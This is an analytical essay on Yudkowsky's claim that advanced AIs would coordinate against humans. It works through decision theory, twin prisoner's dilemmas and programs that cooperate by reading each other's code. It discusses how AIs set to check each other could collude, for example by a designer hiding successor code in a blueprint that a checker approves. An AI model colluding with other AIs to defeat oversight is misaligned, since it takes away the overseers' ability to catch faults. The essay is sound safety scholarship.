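# Would superintelligences coordinate against humans? The decision-theory claim in Yudkowsky's 2022 "List of Lethalities"

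## What the 2022 list claims, and the research it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that could do nearly any intellectual work a person can do. Some proposals for keeping such systems safe use several AIs to check each other. One AI produces a design, another looks for faults in it, and perhaps a third watches the second, so that the people in charge need not trust any single AI. These proposals assume that the AIs will not cooperate against the people in charge. In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently capable AIs would do so, and that humans could not take part in their agreement.

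Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He posted "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" on the forum LessWrong after, by his own count, twenty-one years of work on the dangers of AI. Its 43 numbered items give his reasons for expecting AGI, on the present course, to kill everyone. After several failed attempts to write an orderly account, he settled for what he calls a "poorly organized list of individual rants".

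Yudkowsky opens the list by setting a low bar for success. He would be satisfied with an AGI that performs some world-changing feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people. He also makes clear that he is not claiming anything is impossible in principle. The items concern what humanity is on course to solve in time, given that it must succeed on the first attempt.

Items 34 and 35 come near the end of the technical part, under the heading "Miscellaneous unworkable schemes". They take up two paragraphs and use terms from game theory and decision theory that Yudkowsky doesn't explain.

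### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which sets out MIRI's research agenda, adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". This definition covers only the AI's abilities, not its goals.

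An agent's utility function ranks outcomes numerically by how much the agent wants them. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose utility function counts only paperclips. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Two agents with different utility functions can still gain from cooperating unless they are in a constant-sum game, where one side's gain always equals the other's loss.

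The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the case in between. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose you think the other player will cooperate with probability *p*, and *p* is the same whatever you choose. Cooperating then earns you 3*p* on average. Defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1, which is larger for every *p*. The other player can make the same calculation, so both defect and each gets 1, when both could have gotten 3 by cooperating.

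A combination of choices is an equilibrium if no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of this game. Mutual cooperation isn't one, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Many other games have several equilibria (everyone drives on the left, or everyone drives on the right). In those games, knowing that an outcome is an equilibrium doesn't tell you whether the players will end up in it.

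The calculation with *p* follows causal decision theory (CDT), the rule that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of rival rules that tell an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write in *Functional Decision Theory* that such an agent asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?"

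### Items 34 and 35

In item 34, Yudkowsky claims that humans cannot participate in coordination schemes between superintelligences because "humans can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences". He introduces this reason with "eg", so he presumably has others, but he doesn't list them. He then imagines twenty superintelligences with different utility functions, plus humanity, and describes a "natural and obvious equilibrium" in which "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

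Item 35 is about the schemes. Playing AIs off against each other will, he writes, "stop working if those AIs advance to the point of being able to coordinate" by reasoning about each other's code. In a parenthesis he allows that the reasoning may be about probability distributions over the code, so the AIs would not have to know exactly what program they are dealing with. He goes on: "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". His illustration is a designer of nanotechnology and an AI that checks the designs, with different secret goals, which collude through a logical commitment to share the universe. (A logical commitment is a conditional policy fixed by an agent's decision procedure, which another agent can rely on if it can verify that procedure.)

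The two items contain four assertions, and it helps to keep them apart:

- (a) Humans cannot take part in coordination between superintelligences.
- (b) Twenty superintelligences with different goals would settle on cooperating with each other and not with humanity.
- (c) Sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as one agent.
- (d) Schemes that set AIs against each other therefore fail, once the AIs can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code.

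Yudkowsky states (a) and (b) without a hedge. In (c) he writes "probably", and (d) applies only to AIs that reach a level of ability he does not specify. Item 35 does not rule out that an AI below that level could be a good checker.

Someone could accept assertion (a) and reject (b), because people who cannot follow a negotiation may still benefit from it if one of the parties cares about them. Item 34 contains no argument that none of the twenty superintelligences would care about humans.

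The word "equilibrium" in (b) also matters. If the superintelligences face anything like the prisoner's dilemma in the table, cooperation among them is not an equilibrium in the ordinary sense unless something changes the game. The obvious candidate is their ability to reason about each other's code, which comes up only in item 35. Even then, twenty agents could group themselves in many ways, such as ten against ten or nineteen shutting out one. Calling one outcome "natural and obvious" means claiming that it stands out from all of these, and the text's only ground for drawing the line between AIs and humans is who can read whose code. That may be enough, but it is much less than a derivation.

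Assertion (c) is much stronger than (d) requires. To behave as one agent, a group has to settle every conflict among its members, whereas two AIs that want to defeat an inspection only need to agree about that inspection. Showing that superintelligences would remain in conflict about many things therefore doesn't show that a mutual-check scheme would work. Likewise, an example of two AIs colluding on one task is weak evidence that twenty of them would behave as one agent.

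Yudkowsky also offers a second version for readers who prefer "simplified catastrophes without any logical decision theory". In this version, the designer hides in its blueprint the code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between designer and checker. So by his own account (d) does not depend on LDT, and an objection to LDT alone cannot refute it. But the division has to be visible "to a superhuman checker", so one AI must still be able to read code supplied by another and correctly predict what it will do.

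He also puts the word "different" in quotation marks, without explaining why, when he first mentions playing "different" AIs off against each other. AIs that wanted the same thing would not need decision theory to cooperate, so an argument is needed only when their goals differ, as in his example, where one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, one person assumed AGIs would have the ability described in (d), because they can read each other's source code "and thus trust much more deeply". Another replied that machine learning does not normally produce AIs that can usefully share their mental states, and that early systems might lack the ability unless their makers found a way to train it in. The same commenter added that if AIs draw much of their power from working as a group, each can be less capable individually for the same total impact.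 AIs could therefore become dangerous as a group before any one of them reasoned well enough to reach the threshold in (d). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to the list that same month, disputes (d) on the grounds that such schemes need not rely on the AIs' incentives.

### Decision theory as an unsolved problem

The language of logical commitments comes from a research programme in which decision theory played quite a different role. In December 2014 MIRI announced a technical agenda with six supporting papers, listed in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). One was about corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Another was about how an AI might learn what to value. A third was "Toward Idealized Decision Theory", by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, who also wrote the overview. MIRI later renamed the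 overview "Agent Foundations", to distinguish it from a second agenda MIRI was starting, and planned to publish it in a Springer anthology in 2017.

In the overview, Soares and Fallenstein explain how they chose their topics. They wanted problems that people could make progress on at once, that few others were studying, that mattered for alignment in particular, and that people could not safely hand to an AI. Computer vision doesn't meet the last criterion, because a capable automated engineer could improve it even if its own vision started out poor. But an AI with incentives to deceive its programmers should not be trusted with the question of how to build AIs that don't deceive, and delegating any crucial task is risky before people understand exactly what the task is.

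Decision theory made the list because a seemingly trivial recipe for finding the best action has a gap. The recipe is to work out what would happen if the agent took each available action, then pick the one with the highest expected utility. But a deterministic program in a deterministic world will perform exactly one action. Scoring the alternatives requires describing a world in which the program produces an output that logic rules out, and nobody had a satisfactory account of how to do that.

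Their example is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The copies must choose alike, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each. CDT nevertheless recommends defection, because it holds the copy's choice fixed while varying the program's own, so it compares outcomes that cannot occur. The obvious repair is to let the copy's choice vary too, but it is unclear how closely another player must resemble the program for this to apply. Soares and Fallenstein ask what happens if the other player runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or does the same thing only 98 percent of the time. They call what is missing a theory of "logical counterfactuals" and list it as an open technical problem.

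The supporting paper on decision theory, which MIRI first issued as a technical report in 2014, shows how far from solved the problem was. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe two attempts to formalise updateless decision theory, an early member of the LDT family that the computer scientist Wei Dai had proposed in 2009, and they find both wanting. One of their examples is rather funny. A human and an agent that can simulate the human perfectly each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars; otherwise neither gets anything. The human, who has heard that the agent is a superb predictor, writes 9. The agent foresees this, and the best it can do is write 1. The better reasoner comes away with a dollar, because it was the better reasoner. The authors call the result uncomfortable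 and do not resolve it. (It is also a small embarrassment for anyone who thinks that a player who cannot read the other's code must come off worse.)

One reason given for AI builders to care about this research was that testing is not enough. Both papers describe a genetic algorithm that two engineers, Bird and Layzell, had set to evolve an oscillator. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A system more intelligent than its makers will meet situations and find options that no test covered, so its makers need a theoretical reason to expect good decisions from it.

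The overview uses the history of computer chess to explain what such a theory would provide. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, in an essay on a supposed chess-playing automaton, that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move in a game follows necessarily from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon published an account of chess in terms of trees and backtracking. The full tree is far too large to search, so his account did not give anyone a practical program, but it made clear what a practical program would be approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that would do the same for decisions in general.

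They also thought that an AI could be dangerous without the theory. They wrote that causal reasoning might be good enough to get a smarter-than-human system built, and that the system could then systematically act badly even if its goals were fine.

Soares and Fallenstein's most interesting reason, given what Yudkowsky wrote later, is their answer to the objection that an intelligent system would notice and fix the faults in its own way of deciding. They agree that it would fix some. If a CDT agent knows that someone will copy it tomorrow and make it play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy, it will rewrite itself today to cooperate. But if it misses that chance and someone offers it the same rewrite after the copying but before the game, it will decline, because it then regards the copy's choice as independent of its own. Under CDT, the right choice therefore depends on when the offer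 comes, even though the agent's preferences and the game are the same.

A CDT agent that can modify itself will prepare for problems that start after the modification but stay vulnerable to those that started earlier. The paper illustrates this with a blackmailer who holds a copy of an agent's original source code. The blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost both parties $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the agent would pay. An agent sure to refuse would never receive the demand. But the CDT agent believes it cannot influence what the blackmailer predicts from the old code, so it sees no point in rewriting itself to refuse, and it pays. In one version of the example, it would give up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite that would have protected it. The paper concludes that self-modifying systems which approximate CDT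 "would not converge on a satisfactory decision procedure".

They consider what to do if the theory proves too hard to finish in time, such as asking the AI to work out which decision theory humans would have wanted after more thought. That requires first trusting the AI with this decision, and they doubt that people then understood enough even for that.

By 2019, when he published *On the Purposes of Decision Theory Research*, Dai was not optimistic that humans could definitively settle decision theory in the foreseeable future. He was still interested because he thought it helped with puzzles such as free will and might clarify what rationality is and how philosophy makes progress. He also thought it might reveal ways an AI could fail through a flawed decision procedure, including flaws in how well it negotiates with other agents and how quickly it can commit itself.

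Dai does not present the research as a way to certify that an AI is free of such flaws. A commenter asked how people could trust an AI to remove its own flaws if they cannot verify that it has none. Dai replied that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw, and that any proposed definition could itself contain one, so a search could go on indefinitely without ruling out another. He would rather work on making sure that a potential superintelligence can find and repair its own flaws. He still finds the field more tractable than most of philosophy, because a candidate theory has to solve many problems at once and real progress is easy to recognise, but he concedes that the lack of clear progress in recent years counts against it.

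### From a problem for builders to a skill of AIs

In items 34 and 35 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky presents decision theory as something that advanced AIs will be able to use but humans cannot. He does not complain anywhere in the list that decision theory remains unsolved, and he uses the phrase only once, in the remark about catastrophes that do not require it.

This looks like a real change of role when compared with the rest of the 2014 agenda. In item 23, on corrigibility, Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a consistent mathematical description of an AI that accepts being switched off. In item 24, he says that human values, another of the six original topics, are too complicated to teach an AI on the first try.

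In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein cited recent work by Mihály Bárász and colleagues on programs that cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma by reading each other's source code. They treated it as a promising lead on the problem of counterfactuals. Yudkowsky's 2022 list instead gives the ability to cooperate by reasoning about code as a reason why a safety scheme will fail.

 

The list does not claim that anyone had since solved the problem. When a commenter suggested more difficulties for the list, Yudkowsky replied that he had been "trying to list difficulties more central than those". He may therefore have left a problem out only because he thought it less central.

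The list also leaves open why the AIs would have a sound decision theory if people never worked one out and built it in. Yudkowsky comes closest to an answer in item 21, where he argues that reality corrects an AI's mistakes about the world but not its mistakes about what to value. He expects training to teach an AI, among other things, which outputs will cause "reality to have certain properties", so skill at choosing actions would come with general capability. But a CDT agent is good at working out what its outputs will cause, so it does not follow that training would produce an agent that reasons as LDT prescribes.

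An answer on the forum page *Why is research into decision theories relevant to alignment?* argues more generally that effective ways of deciding are useful for almost any goal, so advanced AIs will probably have them, and studying effective decision theories can help us anticipate how such AIs will reason. Items 34 and 35 also use decision theory to forecast AI behaviour. But this argument is close to the objection that Soares and Fallenstein had tried to answer in "Toward Idealized Decision Theory", where they argued that an agent can judge an improvement by its present standards and reject it. Dai also doubts that an agent will start with a suitable decision theory. In his 2019 discussion, he thinks it clear that humans do not use one from which self-correction would lead to the right one.

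The two positions conflict less than they seem to. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a self-modifying CDT agent does badly when others predict it from the code it had before the modification, but does well in problems that begin afterwards. If a checker bases its decision on the designer's current code, the designer can still change that code, so a designer that followed CDT would have an ordinary causal reason to make its code trustworthy. Some of the collusion in item 35 could therefore occur between AIs that never arrived at LDT, provided they could rewrite themselves and the checker could tell what the new code would do.

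## How an agent can cooperate by reasoning about another's decision

Two AIs that can neither rewrite themselves nor inspect each other may still have a reason to cooperate, if each knows that the other decides in much the same way. The clearest case is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Both know that they reason the same way from the same considerations. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

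A causal decision theorist treats her twin's choice as fixed, because her own choice can't affect what happens in the other room. Defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so both twins defect and each leaves with $1,000.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news if she learned she had done it. If she learned that she had cooperated, she would expect her twin in the other room to have cooperated too, and she would expect to get $1,000,000. She would expect only $1,000 if she learned that she had defected, so she cooperates.

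An LDT agent also cooperates, because she regards her reasoning as a computation that is running in both rooms. Both players will act on its result, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. She prefers that both cooperate, so she chooses to cooperate. She does this without treating her choice as evidence of what her twin will do or thinking that her action causes her twin's.

If the other agent is a perfect copy, you can get this answer without much theory. The LessWrong post *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018) lists only two possible worlds, one in which each twin gets $1,000,000 and one in which each gets $1,000, because a world in which the twins choose differently would contradict the description of the problem.

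### From superrationality to functional decision theory

The idea predates the research on AI. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in his *Scientific American* column that ideal reasoners who face the same problem, and know this about each other, must reach the same answer. They should therefore disregard the outcomes in which they choose differently, and cooperate. He called this superrationality. He also tried the dilemma on twenty friends, using the numbers in the table above as dollar payoffs. Each person made one choice, which applied against all nineteen others. Fourteen defected. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

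Superrationality works for players who are alike because they are all perfectly rational. It is little help to someone who suspects the other player reasons a bit differently. The later theories instead concern the relation between two particular decision procedures. Yudkowsky published timeless decision theory in 2010, a year after Dai's updateless theory. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares (2020) describe functional decision theory (FDT) as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's, worked out largely in unpublished conversations. They also credit related proposals by philosophers, including David Gauthier and Wolfgang Spohn.

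An updateless agent picks a policy, a complete plan of what to do after each possible observation, and scores it using the probabilities the agent held before observing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to formalise FDT with policies, though for simplicity they mostly score single actions in their paper.

### When the other player is only similar

Separately built AIs will not be exact copies of each other, so suppose the other player's choice matches yours with probability *p*, whichever you choose. If you cooperate, you get 3 when the choices match and 0 when they don't, for an average of 3*p*. If you defect, you get 1 when they match and 5 when they don't, for an average of *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating has the higher average when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, or when *p* is above 5/7 (about 0.71).

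Soares and Fallenstein asked about a player who does the same as you 98 percent of the time. With that player, cooperating earns you 2.94 on average and defecting earns 1.08. At 60 percent, cooperating earns 1.8 and defecting earns 2.6, so defecting is better. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the twin dilemma with money, the gain from defecting is so small compared with the gain from mutual cooperation that cooperating is better for any *p* above 0.5005.

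A single *p* hides an assumption, namely that the other player is as likely to match your defection as your cooperation. Write *c* for the probability that the other cooperates if you cooperate, and *d* for the probability that the other cooperates if you defect. Cooperating then earns 3*c* and defecting earns 4*d* + 1. CDT, EDT and LDT can all use these two expressions. They disagree about what to put into them:

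| | How the agent arrives at *c* and *d* |
|---|---|
| CDT | Equal, unless the agent's act physically influences the other player |
| EDT | The probabilities the agent would hold after learning its own choice |
| LDT | Different only so far as the other's choice depends on the agent's decision procedure |

If *c* and *d* are equal, 3*c* can never exceed 4*d* + 1, which is why the CDT agent always defects. The formula also shows that cooperating pays only when the other player's cooperation depends enough on yours. Even if they are certain to cooperate when you do, defecting pays better if there is more than an even chance that they would also cooperate if you defected.

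### Dependence and mere correlation

EDT and LDT recommend the same choice in the twin dilemma, so distinguishing them requires other problems. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Under EDT, the expected value of taking one box is $990,000 and that of taking both is $11,000. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this problem has the same structure as the twin dilemma. EDT and FDT agents take one box, and CDT agents take both.

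The smoking lesion problem looks similar. In this hypothetical, a lesion makes people love smoking and nearly always gives them a fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. CDT and FDT agents smoke. On the textbook reading, an EDT agent refuses because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, though some defenders of EDT dispute that their theory implies this.

Yudkowsky argues for treating Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differently by imagining that a CDT agent could make a binding promise in each, an argument he repeats with Soares. She would gladly promise to take one box if she could do so before the predictor makes the prediction. She would see no point in promising not to smoke, even before the cancer spreads, because the promise would not affect the lesion.

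Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that matters "subjunctive dependence", which two physical systems have when they compute the same function. A working calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo must both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. If both are also pink, their colors are merely correlated, and buying a green one in Paris instead would not change the color of the one in Tokyo.

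The distinction matters for AIs with different designs. Suppose two AIs from different companies have made the same choice in 90% of past dilemmas and expect to do so again. An EDT agent can put 0.9 into the calculation above and cooperate. An LDT agent has to know why they agree. If both picked up the same habits from the same training text, the other AI might have made the same choice even if the agent's own reasoning had come out differently, and in that case the agent should defect. If they agree because both use the same method to decide what to do, the correlation is a reason to cooperate. On this theory, AIs with different designs can therefore still cooperate, but shared training data isn't enough to make them do so.

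Agents with different goals may also be able to cooperate this way. Yudkowsky and Soares define a decision function as something that takes in beliefs and goals and selects an action, so an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples could run the same function on different inputs. A LessWrong reply to a recent critic of FDT shows how such an agent might reason. Twins sit in a red room and a blue room, and their programs are written in languages that differ only in that capital and small letters are swapped. One twin supposes that its procedure ends in "cooperate" and considers the full record of that computation. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the record gives another valid computation, which describes the other twin's situation. Translating between the languages doesn't change the behaviour, so if one twin cooperates, both do.

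Swapping "paperclips" and "staples" should work in the same way, provided the reasoning doesn't depend on which is which. That condition is quite demanding. If one AI has more hardware, or can get half of what it wants without the other's help, their positions are no longer symmetric and neither can use the argument to predict what the other will do. The argument also fails against an opponent that uses a different decision theory. An LDT agent in a one-shot dilemma with a CDT agent should defect, because the CDT agent will defect regardless. So each AI needs to reason this way and have good grounds for thinking the other does too. They might get those grounds by, for example, reading each other's code.

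### Keeping a bargain after the other side has performed

In Yudkowsky's example of collusion, the AIs act one after the other. The checker has to approve the bad design first, and the designer may or may not share the universe afterwards. This is closer to a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the payment, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

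Once in the city, a CDT agent won't pay, because she has nothing to gain by it. An EDT agent won't pay either, because she already knows that she is safe, and learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave both behind. An FDT agent pays, and the driver can see that she will. If death costs the equivalent of $1,000,000 and the driver misjudges 1% of those who would pay and 1% of those who wouldn't, someone who would pay loses about $11,000 on average and someone who wouldn't loses $990,000.

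So EDT is enough for cooperation between copies that choose at the same time, but not for a single exchange in which one side has to trust the other to perform later. That exchange needs either an LDT agent or a way to make a binding commitment. Yudkowsky's version of the story without LDT provides that commitment, because the blueprint itself contains the successor that will do the sharing.

### What a self-modifying agent would turn into

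An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) may not keep following it. If it expects others to predict or copy it, it has reason to rewrite itself before they do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this counts against CDT as a theory of rationality, because following a correct theory shouldn't give people reason to abandon it at the first opportunity. Some causal decision theorists agree that such an agent should rewrite itself, and see nothing irrational in that. For forecasting what AIs will do, knowing what such an agent would change into is more useful than settling this dispute.

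The new agent is called Son of CDT in an entry of the same name on Arbital, an online reference site. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box if the predictor examined it, but both if she examined only the CDT agent that wrote it. The moment of its creation matters because the parent regards earlier predictions as settled, and so sees no reason to have its successor give up the extra $1,000.

The same dividing line would affect an agreement between AIs. Two Sons of CDT that inspect each other's present code could cooperate. But suppose a CDT agent is copied, and each copy then rewrites itself. If neither can inspect the other's new code, they know only that they were alike before the rewrite, and neither will treat that as a reason to cooperate. Two LDT agents in that position would cooperate.

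Self-modification therefore takes an AI part of the way from CDT to the behaviour that Yudkowsky predicts. The argument applies only to an AI that can choose its own decision rule and expects others to predict it. It does not show that a training process run by people would have the same result.

### The dispute over functional decision theory

Few academic philosophers accept FDT. Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the Yudkowsky and Soares paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. After the editors rejected it, he published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). The blog essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) puts the number of academic decision theorists who hold the theory at zero. The essayist had counted Levinstein, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, before learning that Levinstein doesn't hold it either. A commenter on LessWrong objected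 that many accomplished philosophers now do some of their work in industry, and that a significant share of them accept some version of FDT.

Some objections to functional decision theory (FDT) concern the choices it recommends. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) describes a choice between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and taking that box will burn you to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note explaining that she expected you to take Right. You will never meet another agent. FDT recommends taking Left, which MacAskill regards as absurd because you know exactly what will happen.

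The researcher Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that an updateless agent does best by the probabilities that define the problem. People disposed to take Left would meet a bomb about once in 10²⁴ cases, while people disposed to take Right would always pay $100. Before the prediction is made, it is better to be disposed to take Left unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill doesn't think that should matter to someone who is looking at the bomb. Schwarz describes a similar case in which paying a blackmailer $1 once would save you from ruin, but under FDT you should refuse. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

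Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents always do better. Suppose that having children would make you miserable, and that your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against children, you might well not exist. You would rather exist in misery than not at all, so FDT tells you to have children, and you end up worse off than a CDT agent would. One commenter argued that the story contradicts itself once you ask why the grandfather and earlier ancestors had children. Schwarz answered that he meant a case where father and child probably, but not certainly, choose alike.

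The more serious difficulty for a forecast about AI, which Soares and Fallenstein had already listed as unsolved, is that an FDT agent must suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not in fact give. Schwarz points out that mathematicians who start from a false premise are prepared to derive anything from it, including contradictions. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical gap. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about whether the twin prime conjecture is false, even though one of the two answers is presumably impossible, and that people can to some extent notice when someone is predicting them and act accordingly.

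It is also hard to say when two systems run the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and no sign where ours shows a minus. He argues that whether it computes the same function as ours depends on how its users read the sign. The LessWrong reply proposes a practical test, which is whether knowing one output would help you work out the other, and the difference in notation doesn't affect the result.

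That may resolve the calculator case, but it doesn't settle how to treat procedures that are merely similar. One question in the 2026 essay is whether a change in what Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, decides would change what the next version, Claude Opus 4.7, decides. For an EDT agent, the *p* in the 5/7 calculation is an ordinary conditional probability, which it can estimate from past behaviour. An LDT agent needs the part of *p* that comes from the procedures and not from coincidence or common habits, and nobody has a general definition of that part. Yudkowsky's claim concerns AIs with different designs, where the definition is most needed. A rough estimate may be good enough in practice, but two AIs with different estimates could disagree about whether to cooperate.

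MacAskill also objects that a predictor need not model your reasoning at all. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English take two, and the predictor only checks your nationality. FDT then treats the connection as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. The same problem could arise in collusion if an AI checker predicts a designer only from the designer's record. Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), expects early AI systems to be so messy that they can reason about each other only by looking at behaviour, much as people do. Such a checker's prediction might not depend on the designer's decision in the way that would give an LDT agent a reason to keep its side of the bargain.

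### Acting on the theory without its being true

Items 34 and 35 are predictions about how AIs will behave. Even if Schwarz's objection to impossible suppositions refutes FDT as a theory of rationality, AIs could still behave as FDT recommends, and their irrationality would not make the people relying on them to check each other any safer.

 

Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT. MacAskill, also a critic, thinks defecting can be the right act even when a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance if the dilemmas recur or others can tell what sort of person you are. An AI that shapes its own dispositions could make itself a cooperator for those reasons and remain a causal decision theorist.

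Schwarz would instead build a successful agent by giving a CDT agent some concern for others. Suppose each player in the table values the other's payoff as much as its own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 2. Cooperating is better either way, and this doesn't require twins or predictors. AIs that cared about each other in this way could collude without an unusual decision theory, although Yudkowsky's example assumes that each cares only about its own goal.

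A commenter under Christiano's reply writes that many of Yudkowsky's arguments seem to assume an AI that plans explicitly "using exotic decision theory", and that the first superintelligent systems are unlikely to take this form. The objection has some force against a scenario in which two AIs work through the theory and strike a bargain, but less against AIs that cooperate with their copies out of habit or because they absorbed the twin argument from human writing. Researchers can test whether language models cooperate for either reason.

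The objection also concerns only the first such systems, whereas item 35 is about whichever AIs have advanced far enough to coordinate. Christiano complains of a pattern here, in which Yudkowsky identifies an important long-run consideration and then asserts without argument that it matters in the short run. The commenter accepts that early systems might discover that agents with such decision theories are especially powerful and try to build them, but hopes to leave that problem to aligned AI research assistants. People would need to have assistants they can trust by then, and one way they might try to get them is by having AIs check each other's work.

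## How programs that read each other's code can cooperate

An AI that could read another AI's code could work out what the other was going to do and respond to that, without having to guess how alike they are. Researchers have studied the simplest version of this with small programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The payoffs are again 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

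The players' real decision is which program to submit. That decision has an ordinary causal effect on the opponent's program, which reads the submission before acting, so the results don't depend on LDT.

### Programs that cooperate with their copies

Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz has both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

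When both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If a player submits anything else, the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. Tennenholtz calls it a program equilibrium, a stable outcome of a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. The payoffs are unchanged and the players still meet only once, but the opponent's program now reacts if a player switches to a defecting program.

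R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described the same program in the 1980s, and later researchers named it CliqueBot. It is fragile, because an extra space in one copy would make two CliqueBots defect against each other. Two AIs with different goals could both submit the same text, but they would first have to agree on it character by character. A list of acceptable texts would help a little, though someone would still have to decide in advance which programs to put on it.

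### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues sought programs that respond to what an opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. The work came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the paper's six authors, now disagree about whether AIs' ability to coordinate would defeat schemes for checking them.

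Their basic program is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms are also enough for reasoning about programs and proofs, because logicians can code both as numbers. If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

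FairBot's behaviour against another FairBot is much less clear. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, but the other's choice depends on the result of its own search. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the code. The natural guess is that neither program finds a proof, so both defect.

In fact they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for the statement that a proof of P exists, and ⊢ P to mean that the formal system proves P. Löb's theorem is then:

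If ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

In words, if a formal system proves that "if P is provable, then P", it proves P. Peano Arithmetic therefore proves "if P is provable, then P" only for the P that it can prove outright. This is surprising because anyone who trusts Peano Arithmetic believes the statement for every P.

Suppose two people each write a FairBot in a different way. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

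1. If a proof of A exists, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate. So □A → B, and in the same way □B → A. Peano Arithmetic can prove both of these from the two programs' code.
2. It follows that if A and B are both provable, then A and B are both true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can easily turn it into a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in place of P. So Peano Arithmetic proves "A and B".
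5. Since the proofs exist, both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

These steps work even if the two programs have different code. The programs may be written in different programming languages and may even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems share a core strong enough for the argument.

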